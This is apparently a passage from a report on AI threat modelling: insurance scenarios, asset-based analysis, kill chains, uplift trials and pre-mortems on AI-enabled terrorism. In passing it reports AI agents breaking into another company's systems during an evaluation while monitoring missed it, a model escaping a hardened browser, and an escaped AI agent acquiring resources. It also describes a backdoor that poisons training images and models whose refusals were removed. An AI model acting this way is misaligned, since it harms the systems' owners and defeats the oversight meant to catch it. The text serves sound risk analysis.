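For the insurers' answers to be comparable, they all have to price the same event. A terrorism scenario can give the size of a bomb and a street address, and each insurer can then look up which buildings it covers nearby. A cyberattack has no address. The closest equivalent is a product or service that many companies share, so an AI scenario would have to specify at least the following:

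- which product or cloud service fails, and for what share of its customers
- how long the disruption lasts, and whether the attackers destroy data or only lock it
- who is responsible, since many policies exclude acts of war and a state's attack might cost insurers less than the same attack by criminals
- what AI contributes, such as letting a group that could once attack 50 companies in a week attack 5,000

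Without the last item, which is easy to leave out, the exercise would estimate the loss from an ordinary cyberattack. The Treasury could ask for the loss at 50 companies and at 5,000. The difference would give insurers some idea of how much AI would add to the loss if the attack happened.

An exercise like this can expose a problem that no single insurer would notice. Suppose ten insurers each expect to lose $1.5 billion in the scenario, and each counts on the same reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) to pay $1 billion of it. Each insurer looks safe on its own books, but the reinsurer would owe $10 billion in total. If it had only $4 billion, the insurers would be $6 billion short.

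Insurers could not set a premium from the exercise alone, because a premium also depends on how likely the event is. The ten insurers' combined loss of $15 billion would average $15 million a year if the attack happens once in 1,000 years, and $300 million a year if it happens once in 50. Terrorism scenarios also leave out likelihood, but for those insurers at least have a long record of attacks to consult.

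Estimates of insured losses also exclude the losses of everyone without insurance. A small town with no cyber insurance could lose its water supply for a month at no cost to any insurer. If a government used these estimates to rank AI risks, it would give the least weight to people who couldn't afford a policy.

### Starting from one's own assets

A company that uses an AI system mainly wants to know what an attacker could do to the systems it runs, and may have little reason to worry about strangers misusing the same model elsewhere. *Threat Modeling for AI*, an Intel paper (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), therefore starts from assets, the valuable things that need protection. In an AI system, these include the training data, the model, the inputs and the outputs.

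For each asset, the security team records what an attacker could gain, such as the ability to read it, change it or add to it. Some assets matter only because they protect others. A thief who wants encrypted personal records, for example, has to read both the records and the key. The method has four main steps:

1. The team goes through each stage of the system's life, from collecting data to running the model, and lists what attackers could do to the assets at that stage.
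2. For components from elsewhere, such as a pretrained model that the team can't inspect, it writes down what it assumes attackers could already have done, and why.
3. The team breaks known attacks down into the minimum that each one requires.
4. It compares the lists. An attack is in scope if attackers could obtain everything it requires, and out of scope if they couldn't. The team records the possible routes or the reason for the exclusion.

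The team then looks for ways to block the attacks that are in scope. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues contrast this with starting from a catalogue such as ATLAS, where the team checks each step of one attack against its product and has to examine the product again for the next attack. With their method, the team can keep its list of assets and check new attacks against it as researchers discover them.

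One worked example is a filter that blocks racist or extremist advertisements. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a hidden pattern to training images labelled as harmless, and the filter later lets through any advertisement that contains the pattern. The attacker must be able both to add to the training data and to submit advertisements. The attacker may not have to break into anything, because a company that collects material for retraining could collect the poisoned images itself. But the attack fails if the attacker can't afford the advertising space.

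A developer worried about misuse by extremists would describe who they are, ask how much the model helps them, and set a capability threshold. The company with the filter instead gets a list of attacks, each with a route or a reason for excluding it. The company classifies attackers mainly by their access, such as insider or remote, and hardly needs to know their motives. The harm is losing control of an asset, or losing its secrecy or availability. The analysis covers no fixed period, since it remains useful until the system or its suppliers change.

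This makes the output practical for an engineer, who can see which weakness to fix. It is less useful to a director choosing between two fixes, because an in-scope attack might cost the company a thousand pounds or its whole business. The analysis also leaves out the people who see the extremist advertisements unless someone lists their safety as an asset.

If the team puts the abilities of all attackers in one list in the fourth step, it could combine an employee's access to the training data with an outsider's ability to buy advertisements, and find an attack that neither could carry out alone. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues deal with this problem by having the team record separate results for each type of attacker. An employee and an outsider could still work together, so the team should consider that case deliberately.

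Assumptions about outside components are harder to get right. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues allow more trust in a model from a large AI company than in one from an anonymous account, and more trust in a model that many people use and researchers have studied. This is reasonable for one company, but if a popular model contained a backdoor, every company that trusted it for these reasons would be vulnerable at the same time. An insurer covering several of these companies would want to know about that shared risk, but no single company's threat model would show it.

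### What 272 experts expected

Priorities can also come from a panel of specialists with no decision to make. The 272 experts in MIT's Delphi study included academics, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk specialists from banks and other large companies. For each of the 24 risks in MIT's taxonomy, they assigned probabilities to five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and considered ten areas of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms.

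The experts considered two possible futures between 2025 and 2030. If organisations and governments continued as usual, the experts put the average probability of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. If they instead made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. All 24 stayed above 5%.

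These numbers are startling, but they depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. The table applies several definitions to a hypothetical case in which an AI system attacks a power grid without human oversight, kills 200 people and causes $5 billion in property damage.

| Definition | Deaths | Money | Other harm | Does the attack count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | None | Yes |
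| UK National Risk Register, top level | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds | Other measures, such as casualties | Probably not |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None | No |
| MIT's expert study | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | Civilisation-scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Includes harm to fundamental rights | Probably |

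The experts' definition is the strictest on deaths but not on money. American regulators typically value preventing one death at over $10 million, so by their standards a million deaths would be about a hundred times worse than a $100 billion loss. That loss is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. An expert could reasonably think inequality has a 10% chance of causing a loss that size without expecting anything like a million deaths. A "10% chance of catastrophe" therefore means something different for inequality than for biological weapons.

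Adding the risks together is also difficult. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. The real total should be lower because the risks overlap, but the separate figures don't show by how much. For instance, a cyberattack by a criminal using a model's dangerous capabilities would count under two of the risks.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal opinion piece whose writers disclaim any special knowledge of AI, recommends examining the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking probabilities. This is a fair warning about how people might use the study. A single figure for weapons and cyberattacks covers everything from a novice with a pathogen to a state that attacks a power grid, and an assessor can't tell which the experts had in mind. She could use the figure to decide where to look first,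 but she would still have to write the scenario.

The study's findings on vulnerability and responsibility are easier to use. The experts assessed vulnerability by how much people depend on AI systems and how badly a failure would hurt them, and responsibility by who should act, who can act, and who contributes to the harm. They judged AI users and the affected public most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible. MIT points out that aviation and medicine have a similar gap between who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but that mandatory standards and liability help close it.

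The experts also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable overall, but a hospital would learn more from the health care ratings, which were high for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. None of these risks is among the three domains in the Frontier Model Forum's list.

### What the panel can't show

The study identifies the public as vulnerable, but this is the experts' view, and the people at risk may rank the dangers differently. For example, experts can estimate how likely a call-centre worker is to lose her job to AI, but they can't tell from this whether she would accept a slightly higher risk of cyberattacks to keep her job.

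Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. These answers suggest strong public support for caution, but they don't show which harms people want the rules to prevent.

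The November 2026 elections give a better clue to voters' priorities. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about human extinction would have given the same answer. But voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Those measures were about data centres alone, so the results are much clearer evidence of a priority.

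Neither the developers' thresholds nor the EU's four specified risks include data centres. Experts in general do not ignore them, since MIT's panel kept environmental harm above 10% even with mitigations. But the developers' frameworks cover only sudden and extreme harm, so a company could follow one perfectly and still do nothing about data centres, an issue many voters had just voted on.

Official priorities outside the West partly overlap with Western ones. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260, the Chinese committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, sorts risks into those inherent in AI, those that arise when people apply it, and secondary effects. The preface singles out automated cyberattacks, the spread of digital dangers into the physical world, and AI that improves itself faster than humans can foresee or control. Western developers track similar cyber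 and self-improvement risks. However, TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority, so parties that agree on the dangers may still disagree about how much growth to give up to avoid them.

We cannot infer Chinese citizens' priorities from a committee's framework, or the priorities of people outside the United States from American polls. Countries that import most of their AI systems might have different priorities from either. For example, their governments might worry more about a foreign supplier withdrawing a service that hospitals rely on.

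### Who should decide

Some of these priorities conflict directly. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists release new ‘four as’ framework to tackle key ethical challenges* describes a proposal by computer scientists Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde, who note that restricting access to a powerful model makes misuse harder but concentrates power in fewer hands. MIT's experts put the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks, along with weapons and cyberattacks, so a measure against one could worsen the other.

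Specialists are best qualified to judge whether a scenario is plausible. A microbiologist knows which steps amateurs fail at, which most politicians don't. But knowing how much a restriction would reduce misuse doesn't settle how much concentration of power a society should accept in return. Specialists weren't elected to make that choice, and the people affected can't remove them if they choose badly.

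Developers know their models best and can change a test within days. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, OpenAI was well placed to see that its monitoring had missed an important setting. But MIT observes that a company that slows down for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements. That is a welcome admission from a developer, although a large company may also prefer rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

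A public authority can make everyone follow the same rules, and voters can at least remove the people who run it. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports recommendations that the state, not companies, should set baseline standards and have the power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer makes a practical argument for government reviews. He contends that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them.

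Governments may lack capacity as well. Gottheimer's bill would have the National Security Agency review powerful models within 30 days, extendable by another 30, but a developer could deploy its model if the government missed the deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through by default. Governments also buy AI, and an official who wants a model for defence has a stake in whether it is judged too dangerous to build. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work.

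The best solution is probably to divide the decision. An elected government could decide which harms matter and how much risk is tolerable, specialists could judge which scenarios might cause those harms, and developers could design the tests, with examiners checking their work. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposes a similar arrangement. The federal government would set binding standards based on industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent expertise, and government examiners would enforce them. Private verifiers would assist only once their market was robust enough to resist capture.

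Elections give affected people only imprecise influence over a threat model, because a voter can't choose a candidate's position on lateral movement separately from her position on taxes. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a more direct route, in which AI companies' boards would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. These directors could ask why the company had dropped a threat before running any tests, though the rest of the board could outvote them.

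## Researching whether a threat scenario is plausible

A microbiologist may know which laboratory steps amateurs fail at, but she needs a scenario to apply that knowledge to. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways of finding one. An analyst can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to what AI might contribute. The analyst can also start with a model's capability and work forward to the harm it might cause through misuse or accident.

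The Forum adds that effective threat modelling typically combines both. It doesn't explain why, but the two approaches have different weaknesses. An analyst who works back from a catastrophe knows that the harm would be serious, but she can only start from catastrophes she has thought of, and she may give AI a role in a step that was already easy without it. Working forward from a model's abilities can reveal harms that nobody had listed. For example, once OpenAI knew that Astra could break out of a hardened browser, it could ask who would want to use that ability, and against whom. But an impressive ability can distract the analyst from what else an attacker would need, including a motive. If she works in both directions and finds that a catastrophe requires an ability the model has or may soon have, the scenario is worth researching.

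She then has to find out whether the threat actor could complete every step with the skills, tools and time the scenario allows. A scenario can pass this test and still be very unlikely.

### Dividing an attack into stages

The test is easier to apply once the analyst has divided the attack into stages. For cyber scenarios, the Frontier Model Forum recommends setting out a kill chain, the sequence of steps the threat actor must take, and names existing tools for doing so. One, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, has seven stages: the attacker researches the target, prepares malicious software, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs the software, gains remote control of it and then pursues her goal. Another, MITRE's ATT&CK, lists hundreds of techniques an attacker may use in almost any order.

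The analyst can use the Kill Chain to notice a missing stage and ATT&CK to specify what happens within a stage. Being specific matters because two people who both write "gets into the network" may be thinking of different attacks.

The table applies this to an invented scenario in which an outsider with no security training uses an AI system to interrupt the supply from a small waterworks. It merges the seven stages into four and records what the analyst assumes at each.

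| Stage | Attacker's skill and tools | Defences | What could correct the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what the waterworks runs | No inside knowledge, ordinary internet access | Some suppliers' names are public | A check of what the operator publishes |
| Get into the office network | No security training, widely available tools, the AI system | Updates arrive late, staff get yearly training | Incident data from similar operators |
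| Reach the systems that run the plant | Can follow instructions but can't tell when they are wrong | The two networks are partly separate | Interviews with the plant's engineers |
| Interrupt the supply | No knowledge of water treatment | Staff can run the pumps by hand | An exercise at the plant |

If the waterworks later separates its two networks completely, the analyst can revise the third row and check how the change affects the rest of the scenario. The Forum wants companies to keep updating their threat models as attackers adopt new techniques, which is much easier when each assumption has its own row than when they are scattered through a story.

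Dividing a scenario into stages also helps the analyst find the bottleneck. Suppose the outsider's chances of passing the four stages are 80%, 50%, 5% and 50%, each assuming she has passed the earlier ones. Her overall chance is 1%. If the AI system raises her chance at the research stage from 80% to 100%, her overall chance rises only to 1.25%. If it instead raises her chance of reaching the plant's systems from 5% to 50%, her overall chance rises to 10%. Evaluators who tested the model only on research might report a large improvement that barely changed the overall risk. The bottleneck can also move as models improve. Once the outsider has a 50% chance of reaching the plant's systems, three stages limit her equally, and a future model that helped with any of them would meaningfully raise her overall chance.

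A stage with a low chance of success isn't always the bottleneck, because an outsider whose failures go unnoticed can try another waterworks. The analyst should therefore record both how often attempts fail and what happens afterwards.

A kill chain traces the attacker's steps, so analysts can easily neglect how defenders respond. *Event tree analysis*, an older method from safety engineering, handles those responses better. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that the analyst starts from an initiating event and draws a branch wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. In one branch of the waterworks case, staff would notice the intrusion and run the pumps by hand. The paper also warns that people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios as well as the numbers in them. Two analysts could agree on every figure in the waterworks case and still disagree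 about whether the AI system is the outsider's tool or might act on its own.

### Past attacks

Analysts often begin with historical precedents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) introduces its discussion of bioterrorism with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured over 5,000. The case shows that a private group has wanted to kill strangers on a large scale and has managed to make and release a chemical weapon, so analysts assessing a similar scenario don't need to speculate about whether such people exist.

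*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that groups like Aum Shinrikyo could cause far more devastation with AI. The cult's Tokyo attack can't support this claim, because it doesn't show what difference AI would make. An analyst would have to know what the cult lacked and whether a model could supply it. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes Aum as having limited expertise, but the cult had trained scientists, plenty of money and its own facilities, so it is a poor stand-in for an amateur working alone.

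A long record without disasters is also hard to interpret. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, terrorists produced only relatively crude weapons of mass destruction in the two decades after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is good evidence that some stage was very difficult for them, but weak evidence that it will stay difficult. The same article argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

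### Reports of what attackers are doing now

Threat intelligence is information about attackers' current aims and methods. Together with data from companies that investigate break-ins, it can show that a group has begun using a technique or at which stage intruders usually succeed. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers use one such source, the M-Trends report from the security company Mandiant, to see where AI could reduce the labour or cost of an attack.

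In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper cites an attack in India in which someone had consulted AI models about harmful compounds such as ricin. He concludes that the models have some capability, but adds that nobody knows what they could do for someone who tried as hard as possible to get their help. He is right to be cautious, because an incident like this shows only that attackers have thought of using AI and have access to it. To show uplift, investigators would also need to know whether the answers were correct, whether anyone acted on them, and whether a search engine would have done as well.

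Incident data also omits attackers nobody noticed, and it may be least useful when the threat actor is an AI system. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines whether open-source intelligence could detect an AI system that had escaped control. Analysts usually track human attackers through their relationships, affiliations and communications. An AI agent has none of these, although knowing who developed it helps a little. Analysts can often infer a person's intentions from ideology or motive, whereas an AI agent's behaviour depends on training that outsiders may not be able to see. Human campaigns take weeks or months, but an agent could acquire resources within hours, possibly before anyone writes a first report.

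### Interviews and workshops

Interviews can reveal details that never appear in incident data. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports on conversations with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in north-east Nigeria. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 for purposes including studying failed attacks, developing tactics and improving its security. In the version of the article republished by Homeland Security Newswire, a former commander says that trial and error can kill you, while "AI gives you accuracy." This suggests a possible bottleneck. If learning from mistakes is deadly, advice that prevents a few mistakes could help the group a lot, even when the same information is available elsewhere.

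The interviews can't show how much more dangerous Boko Haram became. Former members may misremember or exaggerate, and they may differ from those who stayed. Interviews with twenty-seven people from one organisation also reveal little about other groups. Juelich writes that the uses she found had not reached the level of mass-casualty attacks, so they support a scenario of gradual improvement much better than one of sudden catastrophe.

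Workshops are useful when no single specialist understands the whole scenario. An AI researcher may worry about a step that defenders detect easily, and a security specialist may not know what the newest models can do. Before an event on AI and cyber risk, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) gave participants three papers: one on what the AI and cyber communities could learn from each other, one on the latest developments and how to manage the risks, and one on how to protect model weights.

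Sending participants papers in advance saves time explaining basic terms. It also makes agreement harder to interpret, since participants may agree partly because they have read the same papers. An organiser could ask for everyone's written view of the scenario before sending the papers, then see who changed their mind. Even then, agreement shows only that informed people find the scenario credible.

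### Exercises and forecasts

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an unfolding incident and decide what their organisations would do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests exercises on multi-stage incidents that combine AI with traditional hacking techniques. Such exercises can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act, or that nobody has the authority to shut a system down. The organiser decides whether each step of the attack succeeds, so an exercise can't show that the attack is technically possible.

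*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) used a similar method to examine the American government's ability to respond, but with written scenarios instead of players. In one, a developer's tests show that a model has dangerous biological capabilities. The developer's engineers add some safeguards, but its scientists disagree about whether these are robust enough for the weights to be published. The executives strongly favour open release and doubt the warnings. Meanwhile, about 20 government scientists are studying CBRN threats from AI.

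The scenario draws attention to a decision inside the company that could prevent the harm, which an analyst thinking only about terrorists might overlook. But the executives are sceptical because they were written that way. If real executives had played these parts in an exercise, their choices would have been some evidence of how executives would act, though people may behave more responsibly when observed.

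Forecasting studies answer a broader question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predictions) between 19 May and 10 June 2026 on how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. These estimates are a good reason to research such events but, like the figures from MIT's panel, they aren't evidence for any one scenario.

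The experts' figure also doesn't show how the risk is spread over the years to 2050. A steady 4% chance each year would produce roughly the same figure as a tiny chance until 2040 and a large one afterwards. A decision-maker concerned with the next year would need to know which the experts had in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that a decision-maker given a forecast of a 20% chance of an event still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. A scenario with stages is more useful here because she can see which stage the action would affect.

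### What happened when novices tried

Unlike these methods, a human uplift trial can measure how much AI helps someone perform a difficult task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reported the largest public randomised trial of this kind in dual-use synthetic biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience to work with language models or with only the internet. The participants independently attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

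Hong and colleagues took several precautions against confirmation bias. They registered the study in advance, fixed their statistical analysis before learning which participants had used the models, and had independent adjudicators judge the results. A researcher who hoped to show that AI is dangerous, or that it is safe, would therefore have had little opportunity to score generously or choose a convenient measure afterwards.

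Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) succeeded on the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Different results for one or two people could have reversed the order. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet to about 7 in favour of the models. At the upper end, the models would have doubled the novices' success rate. Hong and colleagues would have needed roughly 320 people in each group to detect a doubling reliably.

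The result is strong evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models enabled a typical novice to complete the sequence, since 73 of the 77 people with access to them failed. It also casts doubt on benchmark scores, a common kind of evidence for the novice scenario. *Superintelligence Strategy* noted in March 2025 that some AI systems without safeguards already outperformed experts on numerous virology benchmarks. But as Hong and colleagues point out, such benchmarks don't measure hands-on skill or the unwritten knowledge needed to make a procedure work. A model can therefore outscore experts on them even if novices who use it rarely succeed in the lab.

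The trial's failure to detect an uplift isn't evidence that the models gave none, so a company would be wrong to write "trial finds AI does not help novices" in a risk assessment. This matters when one success could kill many people, because even a rise of two or three percentage points, far too small for this trial to detect, might be unacceptable.

The result is harder to apply now because the models tested are old. Much depends on why the participants failed. If they lacked manual skill that comes only with practice, a better model might not help them much. If they couldn't work out what had gone wrong, a model that is better at diagnosing mistakes could help a great deal. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports a warning from the Center for a New American Security that AI's ability to troubleshoot failed experiments could help non-state groups acquire biological agents.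 Because an overall success rate can't show why participants failed, a new trial with current models would be much more informative if it also recorded where each participant got stuck.

The participants also differ from the people in most threat scenarios. A real group might have more time, more money and members with some training, and OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons assumes a novice with a basic technical background. But a real group would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, which the trial didn't test. An assessor in late 2026 could reasonably use the 6.6% as a rough indication of how hard the core sequence is for beginners, but she shouldn't use the small difference between the groups to estimate what today's models add.

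### A pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and try to explain how it happened. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues apply this method to a terrorist attack with cyber, biological or chemical means in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026. It works back from the attack to specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments, and considers what current evidence suggests about each. It concludes with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur and outlines two hypothetical scenarios as illustrations.

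A pre-mortem that looks for mistakes is useful to companies and governments as well as the police. It focuses on which of their earlier decisions made a terrorist attack easier, whereas a conventional account would concentrate on what the terrorists did. People making such decisions today can still change them.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a major event means a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The group took these figures from laws on frontier AI, and they match the ones in California's SB 53. Using them makes it easier to apply the findings to those laws. However, the word "terrorist" probably excludes criminals who attack for profit. The figures also don't specify how much AI must contribute. Most people wouldn't consider a bombing AI-enabled just because the bomber had used a chatbot to translate a message,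 but many cases between that and a plan written entirely by a model are harder to classify.

In the interview, Casper said that a very large incident will probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a closed-weight model with poor safeguards. The developer of a closed-weight model can combine several safeguards, but nobody can monitor a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and users regularly remove a model's tendency to refuse and share the result. Casper said that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, finds about 15,000 of these modified versions.

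He also observes that open-weight models have stayed about six months behind closed ones, and infers that an open-weight model might match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. He is much less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less open research and no major incident has occurred.

Some of these expectations are easier to test than others. Anyone can check the Christmas forecast once people agree on a measure of cyber ability. Casper's remark that something will eventually happen can't be proved wrong, because it has no date. An attack that used a closed-weight model with good safeguards would contradict the expectation about the type of model, but after a successful attack people may well conclude that the safeguards must have been poor. To avoid this, someone would have to define "poor" beforehand, perhaps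 by listing the protections a model should have. It might also be impossible to find out which model the attackers used if they ran it on their own computers.

Juelich reports that a month later, on 18 November, the US Government Accountability Office announced that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. This makes an attack with a closed-weight model more plausible, because it suggests that current safeguards can fail. But nobody carried out the plans, and a plan that looks viable to an investigator may fail in a way that the investigator didn't foresee and the plan doesn't account for. Juelich also co-wrote the pre-mortem, so her article isn't an independent endorsement of it, though her interviews are new evidence.

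A pre-mortem assumes that an attack has happened, so it can show how one might happen but can't estimate how likely an attack is. This makes it a good test of whether people mistake a convincing account for a probable one.

### Why a detailed story can mislead

People often judge a story to be more likely when it contains more detail, although adding detail cannot make it more likely. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave a higher probability, but an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension alone, because it is only one of the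 ways a suspension could happen.

Threat scenarios are designed to add detail to vague threats, but that detail may make them seem more likely than the threats they came from. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) criticise policymakers for using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies.

Failing to check whether a threat scenario is plausible can have serious consequences. After September 2001, senior officials in the Bush administration feared that Saddam Hussein would give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, notes that letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States that autumn and greatly influenced the president's thinking. The letters made the scenario easy to imagine, but they weren't evidence that Hussein had such weapons, and Homeland Security Newswire recounts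 that he didn't have any. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians.

Threat scenarios need to be specific, because nobody can test a model against "AI-enabled terrorism". But even if each specific scenario is improbable, the overall threat may not be. If there were 20 independent routes to a disaster, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%. An analyst who dismissed each route as improbable would underestimate the threat.

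A better response is to require evidence for each stage. The fear about Iraq depended on Hussein having the weapons and being willing to hand them over. An official who listed these assumptions separately would at least have seen that the anthrax letters supported neither. Analysts can do this without inventing precise numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* separately judges whether AI will increase the rate of attempted terrorist catastrophes, their success rate and their severity, and gives a confidence level. For AI that helps groups coordinate, it finds a "realistic possibility" of an increase in all three, but with low confidence. Readers can therefore see that this part of the argument is weak, which they might have missed in a fluent narrative.

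Dividing a scenario into stages can also make it look less likely than it is. If an analyst divides one step into five and gives each a 90% chance, the chance of completing all five is 59%, even if she had previously thought the whole step almost certain. She can make any scenario look improbable by continuing to divide it. She should therefore add a stage only when she has separate evidence about it, and she should check whether the scenario could proceed without it.

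It also helps to consider rival scenarios, particularly mundane ones. CTC Sentinel's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools that are easy to adapt, and that many expected AI threats rest on worst-case speculation. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If they are right, most terrorists who use AI will produce better propaganda and carry out somewhat more effective conventional attacks, and very few will attempt anything biological. Juelich's interviews fit this account well so far. But she points out that small gains can add up to new abilities, and former members told her that AI had played an important role in learning to use drones as weapons. Early behaviour would therefore look much the same under both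 accounts, so early evidence is a poor way to choose between them.

Duller, conventional threats may still deserve more attention than they get. Breaking Defense (2026) recommends that AI companies give them similar importance to CBRN threats. A company that focuses only on a novice with a pathogen could be unprepared for an experienced bomber seeking advice, although it might reasonably reserve its strictest rules for the scenario that could cause more harm.

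To make an explicit prediction, the writer of a scenario has to say what would count against it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends concrete triggers based on observable indicators, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. For a scenario about novice uplift, an analyst might write that she will abandon it if a large trial with current models finds an uplift of less than one percentage point, and take it more seriously if the uplift exceeds five points. Most scenarios about rare catastrophes will need intermediate predictions like this, because waiting for the catastrophe would be slow and unacceptable.

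Outside reviewers can catch problems that a scenario's writer has stopped noticing. Carpenter and colleagues propose that some people develop detailed accounts of catastrophes while insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. Dividing the work helps because someone who has spent weeks on a story finds it easier to imagine, and may therefore overestimate its probability.

Independent reviewers may be scarce. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field. Its 29 authors include Casper of the pre-mortem, Chin, who proposed the seven dimensions for classifying catastrophic risks, and Peter Slattery of MIT. Specialists in a small field naturally work together, but a company that asked three of them to review a scenario might hear the same view three times. For the waterworks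 scenario, it could instead ask an engineer who has never worked on AI whether her colleagues would notice that the pumps had stopped.

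## Estimating the risk in a threat scenario

Even if engineers agree that an attack on a waterworks is plausible, a regulator or an insurer may also need to know how often attackers would succeed and how much harm they would do. The formula introduced earlier can give a yearly figure:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × average harm per success

"Expected" means the average over many imagined years. The harm in a real year could be zero or far above the average.

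As in the earlier waterworks example, the probability of success is the product of the chances at each step, with each chance estimated on the assumption that the attacker has completed the earlier steps. That assumption can greatly change the result. Suppose half of all waterworks are well defended, and an attacker has a 20% chance at each of three steps there. At the other half, which are poorly defended, she has an 80% chance at each step. Her average chance at each step is 50%, so an analyst who ignored the earlier steps would multiply three chances of 50% and get 12.5%. Her true average chance of completing all three steps is 26%, because an attacker who has completed one step is probably at a poorly defended plant. Her chance is therefore 68% at the second step and about 76% at the third.

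### A worked example

In a hypothetical scenario, criminals try to cut off the electricity or water that a utility company supplies. They have to get into the company's office network, reach the systems that run the plant, and stop the supply before staff intervene. A successful attack costs $5 million on average. With an AI system, more criminals try, and those who get into the network are twice as likely to reach the plant's systems.

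| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of then reaching the plant's systems | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of then stopping the supply | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 8% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Expected yearly harm | $4 million | $12 million |
| Expected yearly number of successes costing over $1 billion | 0.0008 | 0.0024 |

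The last row assumes that 1 success in 1,000 costs more than $1 billion.

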